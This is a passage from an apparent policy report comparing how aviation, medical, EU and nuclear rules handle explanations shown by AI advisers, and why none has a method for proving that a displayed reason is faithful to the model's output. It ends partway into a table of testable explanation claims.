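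Three other objectives also lack a means of compliance, but the omission matters less for them. EXP-10 calls for an analysis, and EXP-18 and EXP-19 call for training, procedures and warnings, which aviation companies have produced for decades. No comparable practice exists for showing that a displayed reason is valid.

EXP-17 also does not make clear what "valid" means. It could mean that the stated facts are true, that they support the advice, or that the explanation is faithful to how the system produced the advice. An engineer might also take it to mean that the explanation has been validated as the right one for the crew's purpose. EASA's general definition of explainability favours faithfulness, because it refers to reliable information on "how an AI/ML application produces its results". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and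 American policy by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, quotes that definition. However, an applicant who had checked only the weather data could still argue that the explanation was valid because the stated facts were true, and the wording of EXP-17 does not rule that out.

The diversion adviser that acts on the time of day and displays the weather could satisfy EXP-11 and EXP-13 to EXP-16, because its explanation can be clear, suitably brief and on time, and can include a goal and a data source. It quite possibly satisfies EXP-12 too, because the crew can use true weather information to assess a diversion. EXP-17 is the only one of the ten that it would clearly fail, and only if "valid" is read to include "faithful".

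An applicant looking for a method might start with EXP-03, an objective under which developers document the techniques they use to explain the model or its outputs. EASA allows the same techniques to support the explanations for operators. For image-recognition networks, EASA's illustrative list includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, and local approximation, in which a simpler model mimics the network around a single case. Reusing such a technique would at least base the operator's explanation on an analysis of the model, but the applicant would still have to show that the technique gives correct results for that model.

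Experts could also assess the explanations. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulation of UK airspace, lists human-in-the-loop assessments as the expected source of evidence for EXP-17. Experts can say whether a reason makes sense to them, which is evidence that it is plausible, but they would also find the time-of-day adviser's reasons plausible.

The gap grows at Level 2B, where EASA wants systems that can negotiate with the operator. Such a system should be able to propose alternative solutions, support its positions, and choose what information to provide when arguing. A system that chooses information to support a position tends by design to persuade, and EXP-17 would be the main restraint on that tendency.

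Bezzecchi and colleagues report that when developers cannot fully understand a model's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to address the remaining risk. An applicant that cannot prove the explanations are valid could perhaps restrict when crews may use the adviser, or run an independent check on its recommendations. Either measure would make the whole system safer, but it would not make the explanations shown to crews more accurate.

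### Confidence, limits and recordings

The remaining two objectives, EXP-18 and EXP-19, cover how the system's self-monitoring, which an earlier group (EXP-04 to EXP-08) requires, reaches the operator. EASA wants the system to indicate its confidence in each output, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty. The system should also check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain (the conditions the developers designed it for), that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits, and that its confidence doesn't fall below a specified level. The input check covers the distribution of the data as well as the range. For example, a strong crosswind and a short runway may each be within limits while the training data contain hardly any flights with both.

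A system that met these objectives would fill in the percentage and the blank warning space on the imagined tablet. In one respect they are easier to meet than EXP-17, because engineers can compare stated confidence with how often the system is right. EASA expects an explanation to include the confidence figure where needed. The crew must also know what to do when a warning appears, so EASA asks for procedures (EXP-18) and for the information to arrive in time (EXP-19).

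EXP-08 and EXP-09 require recordings, which EASA intends for the airline monitoring its own operations, the manufacturer looking for drift in the data, and the accident investigator. Recording should start automatically before or when the system begins operating, and the data should be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. For an investigation, the data should also cover the system's interactions with the crew, and airborne systems need a crashworthy memory.

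Engineers could use recordings to check afterwards whether an explanation was faithful, although EASA does not present them for that purpose. With the recorded inputs and the same version of the model, they could change "wet" to "dry", run the case again and see whether the recommendation changed. Doing this for thousands of flights would show how often the displayed reasons were faithful, but too late to help the crews who had relied on them.

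### The rules that are following

EASA took the first step from guidance to regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness to support the use of AI in the aviation domains that the Act identifies and later in others. The full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also refers to acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. A method for demonstrating that explanations are valid would belong there, but EASA does not mention explanations in its summary of the proposal.

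In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal in an aviation training publication, EASA names operational explainability as a key element. Its purpose is for operators to understand the system's limitations and intervene safely when necessary. A crew can know those limitations well and still be unable to tell whether the reason on the screen is the system's actual reason for its advice.

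EASA then published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA listed the additions as reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 applications, but did not mention the validity of explanations. EASA's download page still labels the document as a proposed issue. Adding symbolic AI could matter for explanations, because a system that applies written rules can display the rule it applied.

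EASA plans a second regulatory proposal to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. It promised the proposal for 2026 in an announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open for consultation*. In September 2026, AVweb still described the second proposal as forthcoming and reported that comments on the first had closed in March. EASA's terms of reference list the rules on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes among those affected, along with all related certification specifications. The second proposal could therefore give controllers' equipment the detailed human factors requirements it now lacks.

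In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said that it would draw on several research projects to complete the new means of compliance, in particular one called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA lists that project's topics as generalisation (how well a model performs on cases it has not seen), the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. All three concern whether the output is right, so the project's aims did not include finding a method that would fit EXP-17.

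### An industry standard without the human factors

Regulators seldom write detailed engineering methods themselves. They recognised DO-178C for software after an industry committee drafted it, and they may do the same for machine learning. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, which is drafting a standard numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

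The standard applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers set requirements for the constituent, manage the training data, train the model and verify it. They then implement it in software or hardware under the existing standards. This places one development cycle inside another, so engineers draw it as a W instead of the traditional V. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress the step between the two cycles, where developers must show that the model performs on the aircraft's computers as it did in training.

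SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, describes the limits of the first issue. That issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and the model may not keep learning in service. It allows assurance levels no higher than C, with equivalent limits for air traffic management, so developers cannot use it for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also excludes human factors and information security.

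EASA applies the same ceiling. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that it will initially accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B, and won't lower the level merely because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system. This limits how far any safety argument can rely on a learned explanation. If a false reason could lead a crew into a hazardous situation, a machine learning model that generates that reason would need level B and could not yet get approval. Applicants therefore have an incentive to take safety credit for the crew's check, which may depend on the property for which EXP-17 gives no method.

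The exclusion of human factors matters more for explanations than for most functions. A developer could presumably place the routine that generates reasons inside the constituent, require that the displayed reason match the model's behaviour in a stated share of cases, and verify that requirement under the standard. The standard would make the testing more disciplined, but it would not help the developer decide what a pilot needs from the explanation or how many mismatches are tolerable.

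A subgroup of the committee is working on human factors. In 2025 SAE International & EUROCAE said the subgroup planned to choose use cases, identify human concerns and analyse how assurance could address them. The result will be a separate EUROCAE report, ER-43, on human factors concerns in developing safety-related AI. An assessment of concerns comes well before a means of compliance. The committee published its own statement of concerns about machine learning in April 2021, and the standard meant to address them is still unfinished.

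The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 and ER-43 as drafts with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

Both regulators have reservations about the standard, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support the European rules and wants it to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA objects to its emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the finished model.

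### A neural network that recommends cruise levels

The FAA has no counterpart to the ten European objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA as starting from applications and EASA as starting from standards. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out seven principles. The agency wants to work within the existing aviation system, require that AI be demonstrably safe and preferably bring a benefit, and avoid treating AI as a person. It separates models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn, and will begin with the former. It also intends to proceed in small steps, gain experience where the risk is lower, and rely on industry standards.

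The principle against personification comes closest to addressing explanations. Under it, responsibility stays with the designers and developers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that applicants will have to show that humans can understand or oversee the system's decisions. The "or" matters because a crew can oversee an adviser by comparing its output with their own judgement, without understanding how it works.

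In meetings with industry the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model, for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as follows:

- precision, or how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it
- expected error, measured statistically
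- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good the output is
- sensitivity, the change in the output when an input changes slightly
- data completeness, meaning that the data cover all valid input values

None of the six is an explanation, but sensitivity could help to check one. If a display attributes a recommended climb to a stronger tailwind at the higher level, an engineer can reduce that tailwind in the input and see whether the recommendation changes. If it stays the same however weak the tailwind becomes, the stated reason looks doubtful. The FAA wants sensitivity figures to judge how reliably the model meets its requirements, but its list doesn't require anyone to compare them with the displayed explanation. The FAA's preference for testing the finished product would suit this comparison, because faithfulness depends on both the deployed model and the deployed explanation.

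The leading American case is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best altitude to the pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed far more computation. Collins and the FAA chose the function as a low-stakes trial and classified it at assurance level D, where the worst failure condition is minor, reasoning that it only makes recommendations and a pilot is always in the loop.

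The FAA handled the novelty through an issue paper, a document it uses to settle questions that existing guidance doesn't answer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a white paper covering the network's design, intended use and operational design domain, its training data and process, and test results showing that the model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. This account comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer, one of its three authors, works for Collins. The evidence it lists does not include an explanation for the pilots.

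The absence seems reasonable for this function. A poor cruise level would mostly waste fuel, and the crew need a controller's clearance before they change level anyway. The older algorithm presumably also gives testers an independent answer to compare with the network's, which testers of a diversion adviser would not have. The precedent is weaker than it looks for more critical functions. Collins obtained the low level partly because a pilot decides, and the published account does not specify what the pilot would use to recognise a bad recommendation. EASA told Asia-Pacific authorities in 2026 that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough, and suggested that they ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

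The FAA's reliance on existing processes has also drawn criticism in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on how people and AI interact.

### The pilots' case against black boxes

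Pilots, who will read these explanations, have asked for more than either regulator. In December 2025, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They call "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance, and define them as systems whose inputs, processing and decision-making people cannot understand or trace. They also say that AI should meet the same standard as any other aviation system and should not receive less scrutiny because it is labelled AI.

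ECA & IFALPA mainly argue that pilots, controllers and maintenance staff remain accountable for the outcome of decisions they make with AI, so they need a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. ECA & IFALPA add that shared decision-making would blur liability and could lead people to try to shift blame instead of choosing the best outcome. They therefore demand that a system present options and never a fixed outcome, and that the pilot be able to see how it selected the options and how confident it is in each.

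ECA & IFALPA also object to the way regulators talk about trust. They argue that fostering trust as a branding exercise is inappropriate and will make systems less safe. In their view, trust should follow from transparency, certification and training, and should go no further than the system deserves. The criticism partly applies to EASA's concept paper, where EASA accepts that a designer may try to reinforce trust by providing an explanation after a decision. But EASA also recognises there that some explanations should not increase trust, such as a warning that the system has malfunctioned.

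According to Halldale, which also reports the pilots' objections, EASA's response is to limit the risk. The proposed rules classify systems by the authority they hold, initially limit how critical an AI function may be, and prohibit learning in service. Operational explainability and human-centred design are meant to let operators step in when necessary. EASA would therefore permit models that people cannot fully understand, provided that the consequences of failure are limited and there is other evidence of safety. On a strict reading of the pilots' definition, this permits too much. Engineers can repeat every step of the Collins network's arithmetic, but nobody can read the reasons for a cruise level in its weights.

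The pilots' position doesn't specify what would count as showing how a system selected its options, so a display that gave a convincing but unfaithful reason would appear to comply. The position is also hard to reconcile with TCAS II, which gives a single command with no reasons and is arguably the most valuable adviser on the flight deck. The associations direct their demands at AI, and the logic of TCAS II is published, but a future collision avoidance system built with machine learning could hardly offer its crew a choice of options when they have only seconds to act.

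ECA & IFALPA also want investigators to be able to reconstruct reliably what a system showed the operator at any given time, "without bias from the learning model". EASA's recording objective already calls for enough data to reconstruct inputs, outputs and interactions. To meet the pilots' request, a manufacturer would have to store the explanation exactly as it appeared on the screen, because a later version of the software might give a different reason for the same inputs.

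## What do medical, nuclear and EU-wide rules ask for?

EASA requires developers to supply explanations, among other things, before an AI adviser can enter service. Under US medical law, a good enough explanation can exempt software from device regulation altogether. The EU's AI Act and the guidance for nuclear control rooms offer no such exemption. They mostly concern whether people can understand a system well enough to oversee it, and contain little on how to prove that they can.

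### Four conditions for leaving device law

Hospitals use clinical decision support software to suggest diagnoses, tests and treatments. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from the US legal definition of a medical device if it meets all four criteria in the statute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation of these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. This guidance is not binding.

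| Criterion | What the law requires | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors | A program that looks for irregular rhythms in a heart trace |
| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general | A program that draws on sources nobody can verify as well understood and accepted |
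| 3. Recommendations | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A program that advises patients directly |
| 4. Independent review | Its purpose includes letting the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it | A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing which variables influenced the suggestion |

The limits on inputs keep exempt software mostly to material that a clinician can read and judge. For example, a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device. A doctor can therefore usually find the facts behind exempt software's advice in the patient's record.

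The FDA takes "recommendations" to mean options, such as a prioritised list of treatments, and not a specific diagnosis or directive. In January 2026 it said that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that names a single antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, can now avoid regulation. Independent review therefore matters more, because it is often the only criterion left that could keep such software regulated.

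### What the clinician must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information to make independent review possible, though they may use another approach that achieves this. One of its worked examples is a program that applies practice guidelines to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease.

1. The purpose of the software, its intended users and its intended patients. The kidney program is for professionals who have the time and training to understand the guidelines, and the decision is not urgent.
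2. The inputs, in plain language, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be.
3. How the developers built and validated the algorithm. This includes the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own.
4. Relevant information about the patient in question, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The kidney program describes how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each option.

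Most of this is the same for every patient and can go in the labelling. McDermid and colleagues would call only the patient-specific information a local explanation. The January revision added advice to put the information most relevant to the decision first and keep further detail available, so that clinicians are not overloaded.

A doctor can check the kidney program's reasons against the guideline and the patient's record. The program found the option by matching the two, so the reason it displays is close to faithful by construction, as with a cockpit fire warning. Even if the program had a hidden fault, the doctor could still see whether the guideline supports the treatment.

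The FDA gives an example of a learned model, which has no guideline to match. The program was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its labelling identifies the purpose, users and patients, and the decision isn't urgent, but the program fails the independent-review criterion for three reasons. It does not adequately disclose which inputs it takes from the record, the developer gives no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, and the clinician cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendations.

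The last of these reasons comes close to a demand for faithfulness, because whether a variable influenced the output is a matter of fact. But the FDA doesn't specify how developers should identify those variables, and it sets no limit on errors in the list. Developers may need usability testing to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. At the FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what such testing should involve. He also confirmed that software built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review.

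"Basis" is therefore ambiguous, much like "because". It can mean the medical evidence for the recommendation or the factors that led the model to produce it. These are the same in guideline software but can differ in a learned model, where a display of sound medical evidence might satisfy a clinician who doesn't know which factors the model used.

Developers also make the first judgement about whether their software is exempt. They can ask the FDA for a determination, and the agency may ask for usability evidence if it doubts that the software qualifies, but exempt software needs no premarket review. The FDA may therefore never examine the explanation on which the exemption depends. A developer with an opaque model has a strong incentive to add a list of "key variables", and a convincing but inaccurate list could let the product avoid FDA scrutiny for as long as an accurate one would.

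### A sepsis alert from an opaque model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Suppose a hospital installs a neural network that checks patients' records every hour and alerts a nurse when it predicts sepsis. The alert reads "High risk: lactate raised, blood pressure falling", and a routine separate from the network picked those two factors.

The FDA lists almost exactly this case among its examples of devices. A program that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm fails two criteria, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. It may well fail the criterion on inputs too, since the agency treats hourly pulse and blood oxygen readings as a pattern. The relaxed policy on single answers does not cover it, because that policy applies only to software that allows independent review.

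The alert would still be a medical device even if its list of reasons were perfectly faithful, because the nurse is unlikely to have time to review them. The FDA bases this on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which it expects to grow when people must act urgently. In urgent situations, EASA allows the explanation to come later, whereas the FDA regulates the product as a device.

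A slower version of the product would be a harder case. Suppose the same hospital uses a model at discharge to list follow-up options for patients who might develop another infection in the coming months. It reads laboratory results and the discharge summary, and the doctor has an afternoon to consider the list. Whether this program is a device could depend on its explanation. If it didn't describe its inputs or key variables, it would fail as the mammogram program did.

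The developer then adds the inputs, the validation results and the three most influential variables for each patient, as estimated by an approximate method. With these additions, the developer could make a respectable argument for exemption. But suppose the model relies mainly on which ward the patient stayed in, because patients from some wards returned more often in the training data, and the approximate method misses this. Nothing on the screen reveals the dependence on the ward, so the doctor checks the three laboratory values shown, finds them correct and accepts the advice. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that do not omit material information, and a hidden dependence on the ward arguably defeats the purpose of that requirement.

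The boundary between the two versions depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the program's output, not on a fixed number of hours. At the town hall, the FDA explained that a program predicting a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails because the clinician lacks that time. But not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails, and use in acute care doesn't by itself make a program a device. An alert can also be exempt if it leaves enough time.

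### When safe use depends on information

If the sepsis alert is a medical device, its manufacturer has to manage the risk that nurses will ignore a true alert or act on a false one. Two international standards, both of which the FDA recognises, describe how to do this.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard last revised in 2019, requires manufacturers to trace how a hazard could lead through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation and then to harm, and to judge the risk from the probability and severity of that harm. With the sepsis alert, the model might miss an infection, the screen might give a normal temperature as the reason for the low score, and the nurse might be reassured, so that treatment starts six hours late. If the manufacturer can't estimate a probability, as often happens with software faults, it still has to list the possible consequences and take them into account.

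The standard ranks the ways of controlling a risk. Manufacturers should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures such as automatic checks, and only then rely on information for safety and training. A warning label belongs in the last group, and a reason shown to the nurse to help her catch mistakes probably does too. A manufacturer that can reduce the model's false alarms should do so rather than rely on the explanation to help the nurse spot them.

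Two further requirements of ISO 14971 apply well to explanations. The manufacturer must verify that each control is in place and effective. For an explanation meant to catch bad advice, "effective" should mean that nurses reject more bad advice with it than without it, and showing this takes experiments. The manufacturer must also check whether a control creates new risks, as an explanation can when it makes a wrong alert more convincing.

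IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, covers usability engineering. It addresses use error, in which a user's action or inaction leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The manufacturer first describes the users, their tasks and their surroundings, then identifies the interface features that affect safety and the scenarios in which a use error could cause harm. The manufacturer tests early designs to find weaknesses (formative evaluation) and the final design to gather evidence that people can use it safely (summative evaluation).

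IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers that rely on information for safety to determine that users can perceive and understand the information, and that it supports correct use in the intended setting. For the sepsis alert, that means testing with nurses who are busy and interrupted. If the risk analysis includes a nurse accepting a false alert, the summative evaluation should include false alerts with plausible reasons. A study in which the model is always right could show that the text is readable, but not that it helps nurses disagree with a false alert.

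The evaluation, however, concerns the nurse's use of the screen and would not establish that raised lactate had actually contributed to the score. Similarly, CS 25.1302 leaves the accuracy of an airspeed reading to CS 25.1309. A manufacturer would have to deal with a false reason under ISO 14971, but only if its analysts thought to list one as a hazard.

### Three articles for three readers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes its main technical requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. It calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, the deployer. Articles 13, 14 and 86 are all relevant to explanations, but each is meant to help different people.

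Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for a deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. Because of the words "where applicable", a provider could argue that its system has no such capability and needs none, as long as the hospital can interpret the output by other means, so Article 13 does not clearly require a reason beside each recommendation.

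Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The wording of Article 14 fits a nurse with a sepsis alert well, and it mentions interpretation tools as one way to help her, but it sets no measure of whether she interprets the output correctly.

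Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must affect them significantly, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, excluding critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that rank emergency patients for treatment, so a patient ranked too low could ask for an explanation. An ordinary diagnostic device comes under the Act through a different annex, so its patients would have no claim under Article 86.

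An Article 86 explanation could also be complete without describing how the model works internally. The hospital might truthfully answer that the system gave the call a low priority and that a nurse reviewed the score and agreed with it. That answer would explain the decision but not why the system produced that score.

The Act's article on accuracy, Article 15, concerns the performance of the system. None of the provisions on transparency and oversight specifies how accurately an explanation must reflect what determined the output.

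### How the Act reaches a hospital, a cockpit and a power station

Medical devices are in Section A of the Act's Annex I. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The assessment must then cover Articles 13 and 14 of the Act as well as the medical requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, where the Act's requirements apply only through the sector's own rules.

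Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the EU's aviation safety regulation to require that whoever writes aviation rules on AI safety components takes the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Articles 13 and 14 will therefore affect the maker of a diversion adviser only indirectly, through rules such as EASA's NPA 2025-07. Because these rules need only take the requirements into account, EASA can adapt them and could define a valid explanation more precisely than the Act does.

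A possible third route for nuclear plants is Annex III, which includes AI safety components in the operation of the electricity supply. This could cover some systems at a European nuclear power station. The provider would normally assess its own compliance, without an outside body. It is debatable whether a program that only advises the control room would count as a safety component.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A manufacturer of a sepsis alert therefore has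 until August 2028, unless the law changes again. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that chapter's high-risk classification, so the right it grants presumably has little practical effect before December 2027.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to that standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. No harmonised standard appears to contain a test of whether an explanation is faithful. The nearest international document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, surveys aims and methods of explainability, but it is a technical specification, and following it gives no presumption of compliance with the Act.

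Without such a standard, each provider has to decide what "interpret correctly" means and persuade the assessor. It must also document the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, which the assessor could then review. An applicant facing EASA's objective EXP-17 is in a similar position, except that EXP-17 applies the word "valid" to the explanation itself.

### The light at Three Mile Island

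The nuclear industry learned early that operators can misread a display that is working as designed. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that only meant the control system had signalled the valve to close. An AI explanation has the same flaw if it lists the factors its designers meant the model to use and nobody has checked which ones the model did use.

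The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first published NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control room interfaces, in 1981 in response to the Three Mile Island accident, and last revised them in 2020. NRC staff use the guidelines to review displays, alarms, controls and computerised procedures in detail. They check, for example, that operators can distinguish what the plant is doing from what someone has commanded it to do. Under the guidelines, computerised operator support systems should also be able to explain the reasoning behind their advice and indicate how certain it is. An expert system with hand-written rules can explain its reasoning by listing the rules it applied. The same goal makes sense for a neural network, but reviewers would have no obvious way to judge its explanation.

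A companion document, NUREG-0711, covers the process of designing the control room. Its 2012 revision has twelve elements, including planning, operating experience, staffing, procedures, training and monitoring after the plant opens. Decisions about information start with task analysis, in which designers work out what operators must know and do in each task. If an AI adviser recommended reducing reactor power, the designers would have to decide whether operators need the reason, how quickly they need it, and what they would do if they disagreed. EASA's EXP-10 calls for much the same analysis.

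During verification, reviewers compare the displays with the task analysis to see whether operators get everything they need, and compare the design with guidelines such as NUREG-0700. They would find a missing reason if the task analysis had called for one, but these comparisons would not reveal that a reason was false if it was legible and in the right place.

Finally, in integrated system validation, trained crews handle realistic events in a simulator while observers measure plant and crew performance against criteria the designers set in advance. This test is probably the best opportunity in the nuclear process to discover a harmful explanation, because the result depends on what happens to the plant and not on whether operators like the display. But it works only if some scenarios include wrong advice from the system. Even then, a crew that rejects the bad advice may have relied on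 a pressure gauge rather than the explanation.

### What the UK nuclear regulator has published

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no equivalent of EASA's ten objectives. In a policy paper announced in April 2024, it aligned its approach with five government principles for AI, including "appropriate transparency and explainability" (ONR, 2024). World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes ONR and the Environment Agency as finding limited established good practice to use as a benchmark. A later seven-month trial with industry covered computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2026).

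The most detailed work is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report that ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard. It is research, not ONR policy. The report treats the loss of traceability as central to the problem. In a learned component, the training data act as the specification, and no one can trace a requirement to an identifiable part of the model. Adelard adds that it is not feasible to trace a deficiency in the input to its effect on the output.

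This undermines both parts of the case that British nuclear regulators expect for computer-based systems. The first part, production excellence, is evidence of good practice throughout development. The second, independent confidence-building, is a separate and thorough assessment of the finished system. Adelard says that good practice for machine learning is still unsettled and would not reliably prevent faults anyway, and that independent assessors can often do little more than test the trained model as a black box.

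Adelard distinguishes systems that supply information from those that give advice, much as EASA separates Level 1A from Level 1B. Operators can typically check information by other means, but the range of possible advice, and particularly the reasons for it, is much harder to understand. Adelard considers an explanation appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and does not think current explainable AI meets that condition. It accepts that some models, such as decision trees, are naturally easier to explain, and that systems designed to be explainable from the start could do better.

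Adelard's position is stricter than EASA's. EASA requires applicants to ensure, by a method of their own, that explanations are valid, but an operator of a British nuclear plant who followed Adelard's advice might conclude that a neural network should show no explanation. EASA also expects systems to show confidence figures. Adelard regards these as approximations at best, which nobody should interpret as probabilities or use in reliability calculations.

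The report's own definition of explainability is less strict. Adelard defines it as the ability to provide information that will help an operator "eventually trust" the output, by helping them either verify it or find errors. An operator who finds an error has good reason to trust the output less, so including error-finding fits badly with the aim of trust. Adelard seems aware that the concept needs work, since it recommends research to define explainability for nuclear operations. It also recommends studying how operators can detect AI errors by means other than explanations.

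Its most practical suggestion is to derive the requirements for explanations from the steps of handling an error. An operator first suspects an error, then confirms it, reports it, looks for the cause and limits the damage. Someone who only suspects an error may need just the inputs and a comparison with another instrument. Finding the cause requires logs, earlier outputs and a link back to the data, and may be a job for an engineer. Adelard points out that some errors have no visible symptoms, such as wrong but highly plausible outputs, and an operator who suspects nothing will not ask for an explanation.

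For this reason, Adelard expects the safety argument to cover the whole system rather than the AI component. The argument could be that wrong advice causes no hazard, that other safeguards or people will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. If it relies on people, they need time, authority and the ability to do the task themselves. Adelard warns that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", to take responsibility for errors they may be unable to see.

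Under these rules, regulators and standards bodies have accepted methods for showing that people can read and use a display, but no accepted method for showing that a displayed reason is what actually led to the model's output.

| Rules or guidance | Who must understand | What they must understand | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision support exemption | The health professional | The basis of the recommendation | Disclosure in the software and labelling, which the developer judges first |
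| ISO 14971 and IEC 62366-1 | The device's intended users | Information on which safe use depends | Proof that each control works, and evaluation with users |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer, such as a hospital | How to interpret and use the output | Instructions and technical documentation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people assigned to oversight | The system's limits and its output | Technical documentation, with outside assessment for most medical software |
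| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer's explanation, on request |
| NUREG-0700 and NUREG-0711 | The control room crew | What their tasks require | Task analysis, comparison with guidelines and simulator trials |
| Adelard's research for ONR | Operators and those who investigate errors | Whether the output is wrong, and why | A safety argument for the whole system |

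## What would count as a verifiable explanation?

The explanation "Divert, because the runway is wet and the crosswind is strong" contains several claims, and a different result would refute each one. A dry runway would refute one claim. A rerun with the runway set to dry would refute another if the model still recommended diverting. Another flight with the same runway conditions and wind would refute a third if the model recommended continuing. Verification can start only when the developer has separated these claims and stated what would prove each one false.

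Some explanations contain no testable claims. "Diversion advised in view of current conditions", for example, is compatible with anything the model might do. A regulator has good reason to refuse such an explanation, because pilots might find it reassuring even though it cannot be checked.

### Six claims that could be false

The table gives a pass criterion for each of six claims that an explanation may contain or imply. An admissible case is any combination of inputs that can occur in the conditions the developers designed the system for.

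| Claim | Pass criterion | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
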